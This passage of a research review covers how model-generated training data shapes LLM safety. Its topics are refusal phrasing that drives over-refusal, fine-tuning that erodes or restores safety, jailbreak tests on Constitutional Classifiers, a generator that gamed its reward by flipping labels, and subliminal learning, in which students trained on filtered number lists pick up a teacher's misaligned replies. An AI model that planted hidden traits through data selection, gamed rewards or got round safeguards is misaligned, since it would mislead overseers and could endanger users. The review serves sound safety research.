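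Length does not explain the gap. When each reason was cut to its first sentence, making it about as long as a refusal statement, students trained on the shortened reasons still complied with far more of the safe prompts. The order of the results also stayed the same with up to 2,048 safety examples and with students of up to 72 billion parameters.

For the Llama student, moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the middle raised compliance with safe prompts from 39% to 58%, and moving it to the end raised compliance to 60%. This suggests that the effect depends on how answers begin. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it. If every safety answer starts the same way, training makes the model likely to start that way whenever a prompt resembles the harmful ones, and a reply that starts with an apology will usually continue as a refusal.

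The researchers saw a similar effect when they put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to refusing, in front of every reason. Compliance with safe prompts dropped from 71% to 44%. The phrase appeared only in the safety answers, so it could mark them as a class. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% without any statement.

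The researchers also inspected XSTest prompts to see which words most affected the start of the reply. For students trained with the refusal statement, the most influential words were isolated risky words, such as "kill", in 61% of the prompts and words with little meaning in another 30%. For students trained only on reasons, the most influential words were central to the request in 99% of the prompts.

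In a more direct test, the researchers added the refusal statement only to answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. They did this for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot" in turn, then tested each student on 50 harmless prompts for each word. On average, students complied with 61% of prompts containing their own chosen word and 72% of prompts containing one of the other four words. The evidence for "money" is weaker than it looks, because compliance on "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when that was the chosen word, but also fell to 42% whichever other word they chose.

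These results are relevant to any teacher that refuses in a standard form. A few words at the start of the answers were enough to change how a student treated harmless requests, while the harmful content of the prompts and the author of the answers stayed the same. Better reasons after the apology don't cancel its effect, since students trained on the apology and the reasons refused more safe prompts than students trained on the apology alone.

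### One source or several

Training on answers that aren't about safety can still affect a model's safety. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on about 13,500 general questions. They trained some versions on answers from one Llama model and others on a mixture of answers from Llama and three other models. They repeated this with small, medium and large source models, and used the original human answers as a further comparison.

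The harder of the two safety tests combined 40 harmful requests with 28 published jailbreak prompts. A Llama 3.1 judge rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 4 or 5.

| Source of the training answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| People | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| One small model | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Several small models | 59.4% | 39.6% |
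| One medium model | not tested | 21.9% |
| Several medium models | not tested | 28.8% |
| One large model | not tested | 30.1% |
| Several large models | not tested | 50.8% |

All the versions became easier to attack. A mixture of sources was safer than a single source when the source models were small, but less safe when they were medium or large. So the finding in *More is Less* doesn't generalise to a rule that fewer sources are always better.

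In two of the single-source conditions, the student was trained on its own answers. The 70B student did better with this data than with any other, while the 8B student did worst with it. Training a model on its own answers is evidently not enough to preserve safety when the data consists of ordinary questions with no examples of refusing.

On harmful requests without a jailbreak, the 8B student's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.3% to 47.2% after training on human answers, but was at most 3.9% after training on synthetic answers. The student trained on human answers often wrote replies too poor to be useful, such as a list of 52 almost identical suggestions in answer to a question about stealing from an office. When a jailbreak worked on a student trained on synthetic answers, the reply was usually competent, which makes the failure more dangerous.

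Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human text moves the student further from its original behaviour and so overwrites more of its safety training. Their perplexity measurements support the first half of that claim. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so unfamiliar text scores higher. For the 8B student, median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on those of other small models and 7.0 on human answers. Distance from the student's own writing could therefore explain the results on plain requests, but not those on jailbreaks, where the most familiar data gave the worst result.

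Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that using several large sources does harm because different models follow different safety rules, which confuses the student. This is a guess, since the training questions were general. The single source was always a Llama model, like the students, so the comparison changed the source's model family as well as the number of sources. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from that of mixing models with different styles and training.

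### One borrowed refusal

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that training on another model's answers can also restore safety, and that one answer may be enough. They damaged safety-trained chat models by fine-tuning them, then trained them for ten passes on a single example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines."

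Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the single refusal then brought it down to zero. For Mistral-7B the rate went from 23.6% to 98.5% and then to 16.4%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.1% to 98.8% and then to 10.0%. All three models ended slightly safer than they were before the harmful training. The refusal also restored safety in models that had become less safe after ordinary fine-tuning on database queries, maths or summaries, and it barely affected the students' new skills.

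An algorithm chose the refusal from 256 candidates as the example that would best restore the original model's behaviour on harmful prompts while preserving the new skills. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is older than all three students, wrote all the candidate answers. The Mistral and Qwen models therefore recovered by training on a refusal from a different model family, which would be surprising if training on an unfamiliar model's answers were harmful in itself.

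The students must have kept most of their knowledge of what to refuse through the damage, because one example can't teach it across the whole range of harmful requests. The example brought that knowledge back into use. Zhang and colleagues explain mathematically that the weight changes from one safety example lie mostly along a few directions, which run almost opposite to those from harmful training. A small step along these directions can therefore undo much of the damage.

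The repair may increase over-refusal. The chosen answer opens with an apology and gives no specific reason, and refusals of this form increased over-refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*. The main tests would not detect this problem, because they measured usefulness on the three fine-tuning tasks and two general benchmarks, none of which is designed to test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Why the results differ

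Answers from another model ruined safety training in one of these experiments, weakened it in another and repaired it in a third. These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because the researchers gave the student models different tasks.

| Study | Training method | Student at the start | Amount of data | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Preference pairs | Base model with some safety training | 10,000 pairs | Source of each answer, and whether anyone ranked them |
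| Zhang and colleagues, o1-mini | Imitation | Safety-trained chat model | 28,190 answers, or 16,115 simple refusals | Whether nuanced answers stayed in |
| *Refuse without Refusal* | Imitation | Base model | 256 safety and 1,024 general answers | Structure of the refusals |
| Schaffelder and Gatt | Imitation | Safety-trained chat model | About 13,500 general answers | Kind and number of sources |
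| Zhang and colleagues, one refusal | Imitation | Safety-trained chat model after damage | One answer | Which damage the refusal had to repair |

Training method matters most for the source cue. In preference pairs, the teacher can be the author of every preferred answer and the student the author of every rejected one, so training rewards the student for moving away from its own style. Imitation has no rejected answers, so the author's style can't separate good answers from bad ones in this way, but it can still mark a whole class of prompts. If a teacher writes only the refusals and someone else writes the ordinary answers, the student learns to associate the teacher's openings with risky words, much as it did with "Thank you for asking!"

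The amount of data limits how much a student can change by imitating its teacher. One short refusal, even in an unfamiliar style, changes little besides the student's tendency to refuse. Tens of thousands of long answers also change its tone, layout and depth of detail, and are more likely to disrupt its existing safety training. But the outcome doesn't depend on quantity alone, since after training on o1-mini's 16,115 simple refusals, the Llama and Qwen students were safer than before, while the Gemma student was less safe.

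A student model that has already learned to refuse only needs to keep or recover that behaviour, so crude examples may be enough. A base model has to learn from the new data which requests to refuse, so flaws in the answers matter more. None of the experiments trained both kinds of model on the same answers, so their results can't be used to measure how much this difference contributes.

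## Experiments that train safety classifiers on generated examples

A safety classifier only has to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe text. It doesn't write answers, so it can't reproduce a teacher's apologies or layout as a chat model does. Generated data can still put the boundary in the wrong place if it leaves out kinds of unsafe text that real users write, or if the safe and unsafe examples have different authors and so contain cues to their source.

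A test set generated by the same teacher model can hide both faults. Suppose 95% of the teacher's unsafe requests mention a weapon, but only half of those from real users do. A classifier that only detects mentions of weapons will catch 95% of the unsafe requests in the teacher's test set and 50% in use. A test set generated by another model is less likely to hide the faults, but models can share the same patterns. The most informative test uses text from real users, labelled by people.

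Researchers report several measures of classifier performance. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. F1 combines precision and recall at one cut-off score. AUPRC and AUROC measure how well the classifier's scores rank unsafe texts above safe ones across all cut-offs. A perfect classifier scores 1 on each measure.

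### Adding harmful requests to a dataset

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted a guard model small enough to run on a phone. They trained a student with 435 million parameters to imitate Llama-Guard-3, which has 8 billion, on the existing WildGuardMix dataset. To widen the range of harmful requests, they had a small Gemma model write 100,000 new ones. A second model wrote a refusal to each, a third wrote a harmful answer, and Llama-Guard-3 labelled the results. The table shows the student's AUPRC on four public test sets.

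| Test set | Without generated requests | With generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.836 |

Nearly all of the gain came from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan et al., 2025) describes ToxicChat as manually collected and OpenAI Moderation as drawn from real interactions, but classes the other two sets as synthetic. So the generated requests helped most on text that came from people, which is the opposite of what a teacher artefact would produce. But the pattern has other possible explanations. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation contain only prompts, while the other two sets include answers, and the student had already trained on data from the same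 source as the WildGuardMix test.

The much cruder method of swapping, inserting and deleting words in the existing examples achieved half of the average gain from generated requests, raising AUPRC to 0.816. The gains from generated requests shrank as their number grew from 20,000 to 100,000. The HarmAug team suspects that many requests were redundant because Gemma wrote each one without seeing its earlier ones. Gemma was the smallest of the six generators that the team tried, and its requests gave the highest average AUPRC.

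Average F1 rose only slightly, from 0.727 to 0.736. Better ranking doesn't guarantee better decisions, because the cut-off may be in the wrong place. The mismatch was larger when Ilin and colleagues at Apple added 10,000 generated examples to a small classifier's training data. On ToxicChat, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.737 to 0.783, but F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.572. A developer could probably recover much of that loss by resetting the cut-off using real prompts.

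Ilin and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. The generator soon learned to earn the reward by writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa. The classifier's correct verdicts then counted as errors because they didn't match the requested labels.

### Does diversity predict detection?

Activation steering changes what a model writes by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity, for example one associated with toxic text. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used it to generate four kinds of bad output: toxic text, hallucinations, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and answers unfaithful to a source document. They replaced the bad examples in existing training sets with steered ones, kept the original good examples and trained a Mistral-7B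 detector. For comparison, they trained other detectors on bad examples produced by prompting the same model.

All the test texts came from the original datasets, not from steering or prompting. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Concept | Original bad examples | Prompted examples | Best of 28 steering settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
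| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

Generated examples were worse than the originals for every concept, and much worse for sycophancy. They may have been poor imitations of the behaviour. The detector may also have learned to recognise the generator, since one model wrote all the bad examples in its training data and none of the good ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

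Steering beat prompting on three concepts, but that result compares the best of 28 steering settings with a single prompting run. Only 29 of the 112 steering runs did better than prompting, and 19 of those were for unfaithfulness.

Stronger steering made outputs less varied in seven of eight combinations of model and concept. To find out whether this mattered, Deshpande and colleagues compared detection scores with measurements available before training a detector. Existing practice is to combine how strongly the text shows the target behaviour with how coherent it is. This combination correlated with AUROC at 0.38 for sycophancy and −0.05 for unfaithfulness. Adding the most helpful of three diversity measures raised the correlations to 0.43 and 0.27.

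The improvement is modest, and with 28 runs per concept, the 0.27 is not statistically significant. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone did much better, at 0.60. In another 24 runs that steered a single layer of the model, the combined scores had correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. Diversity is worth including when choosing settings, but these results don't show that it predicts detection on its own, because none of the six signals tested was diversity alone.

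Length is another possible cue. Steering mostly shortened the smaller model's answers and lengthened the larger one's, while the good examples kept their natural lengths. Deshpande and colleagues warn that a detector could overfit to such changes and recommend testing it on an independent collection of real harmful text.

### Starting from a handful of real cases

Some behaviours are so rare that a developer has only a few real examples. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this problem using spam and dishonesty. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on a handful of positive examples and up to thousands of negative ones.

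Adding variants of the positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, so five real examples with variants would be worth roughly ten real examples at best. Adding too many variants made the probes worse, probably because variants reword known cases without adding new kinds of case. In large numbers, they would mostly teach the probe how the generator rewrites text.

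With one to ten positive examples, keeping all the negative examples worked better on average than cutting them down to the same number. A developer with few harmful examples therefore doesn't need to generate enough to balance the classes.

### Real safe queries and generated unsafe ones

Companies often have many harmless queries in their logs but few that break their rules. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built guards for two applications at JPMorgan Chase. One had to catch prompt injections (attempts to override an application's instructions) in a search tool for financial reports, and the other had to catch off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot.

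In Fence's training data, every safe example was a real query and every unsafe one was synthetic, so an example's source determined its label. The pipeline is designed to make the synthetic queries hard to tell from real ones. After one model generates queries, a second receives one real and one generated query, predicts which is which and explains its choice. A third model uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, and the cycle repeats.

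The team first tried to improve the second model's instructions as well, but the model drifted from spotting synthetic queries to spotting harmful ones, which were the same queries in this data. A guard trained on the same data could do the reverse and flag queries because they look synthetic.

The test sets, however, contained only real queries that people had labelled. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

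| Guard | Prompt injection | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard, full pipeline | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Small guard, one-pass generation | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Small model before training | 0.45 | 0.44 |

In the prompt-injection experiment, the full pipeline beat one-pass generation on real queries, and a 1-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.2. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions so that the researchers' prompting skill would not affect the comparison. A carefully tuned prompt might have narrowed the gap.

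The off-topic result is weaker than it looks. Of the 200 test queries, 154 were safe, so a guard that approved everything would be right 77% of the time and have a macro F1 of 0.44. The full pipeline's guard was right 76% of the time. Its macro F1 was higher because it caught some off-topic queries, but it made about as many mistakes as a guard that approved everything. The results also don't show why the full pipeline helped. Its queries may have carried fewer source cues or been closer in topic to real ones.

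### Imitating the text a guard will see

Most public datasets of health advice contain human-written text, but a classifier that checks a chatbot's output has to handle model-written text. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) tried to address this mismatch at IBM. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a text from an existing dataset and had it generate a question that the text could answer, then answer that question. The new answer had similar content to the original text but was written in a chatbot's style.

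The generated texts didn't always match the labels of their source texts. A person labelled one example from each cluster of similar texts, and the rest of the cluster received the same label. By these labels, only 38% of the texts generated from health advice still contained health advice, so copying the original labels would have mislabelled most of them. In a check of 120 texts, the cluster labels were right for 111, and eight of the nine mislabelled texts discussed health without giving advice.

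The team trained a detector with about 400 million parameters on different mixtures and tested it on HeAL, a separate benchmark.

| Training data or model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Generated text | 82.1% | 76.4% |
| Both, mixed | 80.6% | 76.4% |
| First stage only | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| Both stages | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 93.4% |

The first stage trained the detector on the existing health datasets and generated text about unrelated subjects. The second stage used only generated text about health. Using both stages gave the best accuracy, but the advantage over GPT-4o was significant only at the 90% level, and GPT-4o missed far less advice.

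The result after one stage may have been poor because none of the generated text contained health advice, so the detector could learn to treat a chatbot's style as a sign of "no advice". The second stage would have removed this cue, because the generated text then included examples with and without advice. Cheng and colleagues also tried the two kinds of generated text in reverse order and report a lower accuracy of 81.3%. But the four published figures for that run are identical to those for Llama-3-70B, which suggests a copying error, so it is uncertain whether the original order helped.

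### A known shortcut that generated data did not strengthen

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, directly tested whether synthetic data reinforces a shortcut in natural language inference, the task on which Gururangan and colleagues found annotation artefacts. Models trained for this task often predict that one sentence implies a second if the second uses only words from the first. This rule fails for "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer", which use the same words but describe different events.

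The researchers trained one Llama-2-7B model to classify sentence pairs and another to write them, both on the MultiNLI dataset. They took the classifier at six stages of training and trained each version further on up to 73,080 original or generated pairs. They then tested the classifiers on two sets of pairs that the generator had not written. One came from MultiNLI, and the other was HANS, which Pavlick and two other colleagues had designed in 2019 to catch this shortcut and two related ones.

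Zhang and Pavlick expected generated data to raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS. This happened clearly at only one of the six stages. Original data usually raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than generated data did, but by a smaller margin than they had expected.

Their counts help to explain the null result, because complete word overlap was more frequent in the generated data but hardly more reliable as a cue. It occurred in 3.9% of the generated pairs whose second sentence followed from the first, against 1.6% of the original ones, but it also became more common under the other two labels. When there was complete overlap, the second sentence followed in about 90% of the original pairs and 92% of the generated ones.

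The researchers also built a deliberately biased set in which the second sentence followed from the first whenever the overlap was complete, and only then. Accuracy then dropped towards zero on the HANS pairs where this shortcut fails. This shows that the classifiers could learn the shortcut and the test could detect it, which makes the null result more convincing. However, the result covers only one shortcut and one small generator. That generator had trained on hundreds of thousands of human-written pairs, whereas most safety teachers work from a short prompt.

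### Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a laboratory using generated data to train classifiers for its own products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permitted high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals.

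A model trained only to be helpful wrote requests covering both lists, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translated and paraphrased the text, wrapped it in known jailbreaks and generated new attacks. Because the same model wrote both harmful and harmless examples, authorship was a weaker clue to the label than in Fence. The team also added harmless text from outside contractors, which could have made authorship a somewhat stronger clue again.

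In the main test, about 183 active human participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more writing attacks on a prototype, and none found a single method that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. The generated data was not the only cause of this, because the team had deliberately favoured security when setting up the prototype.

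They then expanded the list of harmless content, added more variations of the training text and reset the cut-offs. These changes lowered the refusal rate on real traffic to about 1.74% for the version covering the original range of weapons. A version restricted to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, a web summary of the work, reported that this increase was not statistically significant. The chemical-weapons version also blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. That test is less independent than the one with human attackers, because the same team assembled the attempts with the help of language models.

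The classifiers learned from mostly generated text to rank requests by how suspicious they were, but the team relied partly on real conversations to decide how suspicious a request had to be before the system blocked it. They chose these cut-offs using OR-Bench and WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and capped the share of harmless requests that the system could refuse.

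In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the same method of generating data but changed the system around it. The older output classifier read an answer without the question, so attackers could disguise harmful answers in language that only the question explained. The new classifiers read both together, and a first check that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic when Anthropic ran it without letting it block anything. In 1,700 hours of attacks by people, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

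Refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% mean 3,800 and 500 refusals per million conversations. If only 100 of those million conversations were harmful, at least 3,700 of the 3,800 refusals and 400 of the 500 would be mistakes. A test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples would not show this. The design, the underlying models and the cut-offs changed while the data recipe stayed the same, so the drop to 0.05% is not evidence of better training data.

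Averages over all traffic also hide mistakes near the boundary. Sharma and colleagues found that the chemical-weapons classifiers raised wrongful refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and the system wrongly refused a tenth of those, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, but a chemistry student would find the system unreliable.

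## Traits passed on through data that does not show them

A developer who reads a dataset closely can find a stock apology or an overused sentence form. But in some experiments, student models acquired a teacher model's trait from text that showed no visible sign of it.

### Changes nobody asked for

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) measured what student models pick up from a teacher model when the prompts are ordinary. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each answered the 52,000 prompts from Alpaca. The team trained three students (those two models and Llama 2 13B) on each set of answers, then compared each student with the same model before that training.

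General performance changed little, but average answer length more than doubled when Mixtral learned from Llama 2 7B and when Llama 2 7B learned from Mixtral. Since the increase happened in both directions, the students can't simply have been copying a wordier teacher. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six students, and by 40% in the worst case. Two of the six had trained on their own answers, so at least one student became more toxic without learning from another model. The team suggests that the students forgot some of their safety training.

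The students' preferences as judges did move towards the teacher. After training on Llama 2 7B's answers, Mixtral chose answers from Llama-based models 4.4 percentage points more often, and its agreement with human judges fell by almost 10 points. The student's base model still influenced its preferences more than the new data did. A developer who later used such a student as a judge could pass some of the teacher's preferences to another dataset.

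### Owls in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining lists, leaving out the instruction about owls, and asked this student for its favourite animal.

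The student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to the press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026). The figure was 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. That student also trained on number lists, so the numbers task alone can't explain the difference.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports it for step-by-step reasoning too. Teachers also passed on a preference when it came from fine-tuning rather than an instruction.

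Cloud and colleagues also generated number lists with a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with negative associations, but the student trained on them still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* is named after a student's reply to a user who had had enough of her husband. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity. These selected answers don't show how often the students replied this way, but they show that the transfer isn't limited to harmless preferences.

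When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's replies, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, even though the dataset contained the same numbers. Their order, or their fit with the prompt, must have mattered for that model. Transfer also occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. If the lists had contained a message about owls that any capable model could decode, students from other families should have learned it too.

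### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher and student start with identical weights. If the teacher takes a small training step towards a trait, and the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any input, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's.

Write $\theta_0$ for the shared starting weights and $L_T$ for the loss that measures how far a model is from having the trait. The teacher's step changes its weights by $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The student sees some input $x$, such as a list of numbers, and adjusts its output towards the teacher's. Let $J$ be the matrix showing how each output on $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. If the student minimises squared error with a small step size $\eta$, its weights change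 by approximately

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

because a squared length can't be negative. The teacher moved downhill on $L_T$, so the student's loss on the trait also falls or stays the same, to a first approximation.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Its preference for owls equals the first weight, and its output on number lists equals the sum of the two. Raising the teacher's first weight by 1 therefore also raises its number output by 1. That output does not show which weight changed, so a student trained only on it raises both weights a little, and its preference for owls grows slightly. Now suppose a different student starts with the same number output but calculates it as the second weight minus the first. Training this student to raise its output lowers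 its first weight, which weakens its preference for owls.

The theorem allows the overlap to be zero, which happens if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student sees. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), which works through a similar one-step case, states a corresponding condition. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found networks in which this nearly happened. Their teachers had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes. The students had the same starting weights as the teachers and learned only to match their outputs on handwritten digits. Two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion, while a narrow network of a simpler kind passed on about 41%.

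The theorem also covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small image classifier with 13 outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits using ten of them. The student started with the same initial weights and was trained only on random noise, to match the teacher's other three outputs. It still classified digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing gives 10%.

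At each training step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were slightly aligned on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the teacher's other outputs as well as before. The whole effect therefore came from this slight alignment, accumulated over hundreds of steps.

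A student language model is usually trained only on the words or numbers sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's full probabilities, so each example is a noisy measurement of how the teacher has changed. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning have usually needed tens of thousands of examples, and this noise may be the reason.

### One direction inside the model

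Blank and colleagues argue that instructing a teacher model to love cats acts much like adding a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations. They argue that training a student on the numbers this teacher generates gives the student a similar vector.

The researchers calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between the model's activity with the cat instruction and with a neutral one, and the student's vector as the average change in its activity after fine-tuning. During training, the student's vector became steadily more similar to the teacher's, while students of a neutral teacher showed little similarity. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the lists but kept the cat instruction, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Adding the vector without any instruction produced lists that did pass on the preference. Removing the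 learned vector from a trained student eliminated over half of its preference.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Qwen2.5-7B's students mostly learned to favour those that a steering vector could make the model itself favour, with a correlation of 0.75. Both steering and subliminal learning failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

According to Blank and colleagues, a vector for cats makes a model talk more about cats, as its meaning suggests, but also slightly changes the model's choice of numbers because of an accident of that model's wiring. Filtering the data removes the talk of cats, but a student with the same wiring can still reproduce the numbers by learning the vector, and it then acquires the love of cats. In a different model, the vector for the same trait changes the numbers in other ways. Steering OLMo with its own vector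 made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

This is the best-tested explanation, but it is incomplete. The vector did not reproduce the whole effect in Qwen, and most of the teachers got their traits from instructions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found that steering success correlated with transfer in a much smaller model, but the correlation was no longer detectable after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference.

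### Numbers without a teacher

Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number at the start of a reply, then replaced every number in another set of lists with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists kept none of the teacher's ordering. They still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Frequencies alone can therefore be enough to transfer a bias in some models, even though shuffling removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

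Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They filled about 20,000 lists with uniformly random numbers and trained Llama-3.2-1B on them. For each number, they estimated whether learning to predict it would make the model more or less likely to call the elephant its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left the 27% of numbers most unfavourable to that answer out of the loss, so the model still read those numbers but did not learn to predict them.

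The share of answers naming the elephant rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out the most favourable numbers instead reduced the share almost to zero, and leaving out a random selection barely changed it. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models trained the same way from different random starting weights.

The researchers call the note preliminary and don't know why the method works, but it shows that a trait can enter a dataset through selection alone, without a biased author. In the notation used earlier for teacher bias, even if $q(x)$ is purely random, selection through the acceptance step $a(x)$ can still produce a student that loves elephants. The selection here was deliberate and needed access to the model's internal calculations, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary filters do this by accident. It is also compatible with the steering-vector account,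 since the elephant-loving students may have learned a vector too.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that works on the preference pairs used in safety training. The method scores each pair in an existing dataset by how much an instruction such as "you love owls" raises a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. A student trained only on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the instructed preference, even though the method adds no new answers.

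### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The rank sets how many independent directions the change to the weights can take. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the training method was responsible for the transfer.

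Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with only 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more lists. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't essential to it.

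Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights also strengthened the transfer. This is a problem for developers, who use such penalties to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suspect that these constraints favour simple solutions. For a student trained to match thousands of lists, a general preference for cats may be simpler than many separate adjustments to its numbers.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that whether a transferred trait shows up can depend on the instruction at the top of the conversation. They trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an instruction at the top of each conversation telling the student that it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that same instruction, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default instruction. A developer who tested it only under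 the default would have concluded that nothing had transferred.

Whether a test detects a trait also depends on its wording. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when asked for a short story.

### Teachers from another family

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, a 2026 paper, argues that the teacher and student must share their initial weights. Results from Tang and colleagues count against a strict version of that claim. They trained students on number lists from teachers that differed from the students in various ways, and counted the runs in which the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The table shows results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters unless it gives another model or size. The last column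 covers only the runs that beat every control.

| Difference between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Initial random weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Size (160 or 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Architecture (Pythia or OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

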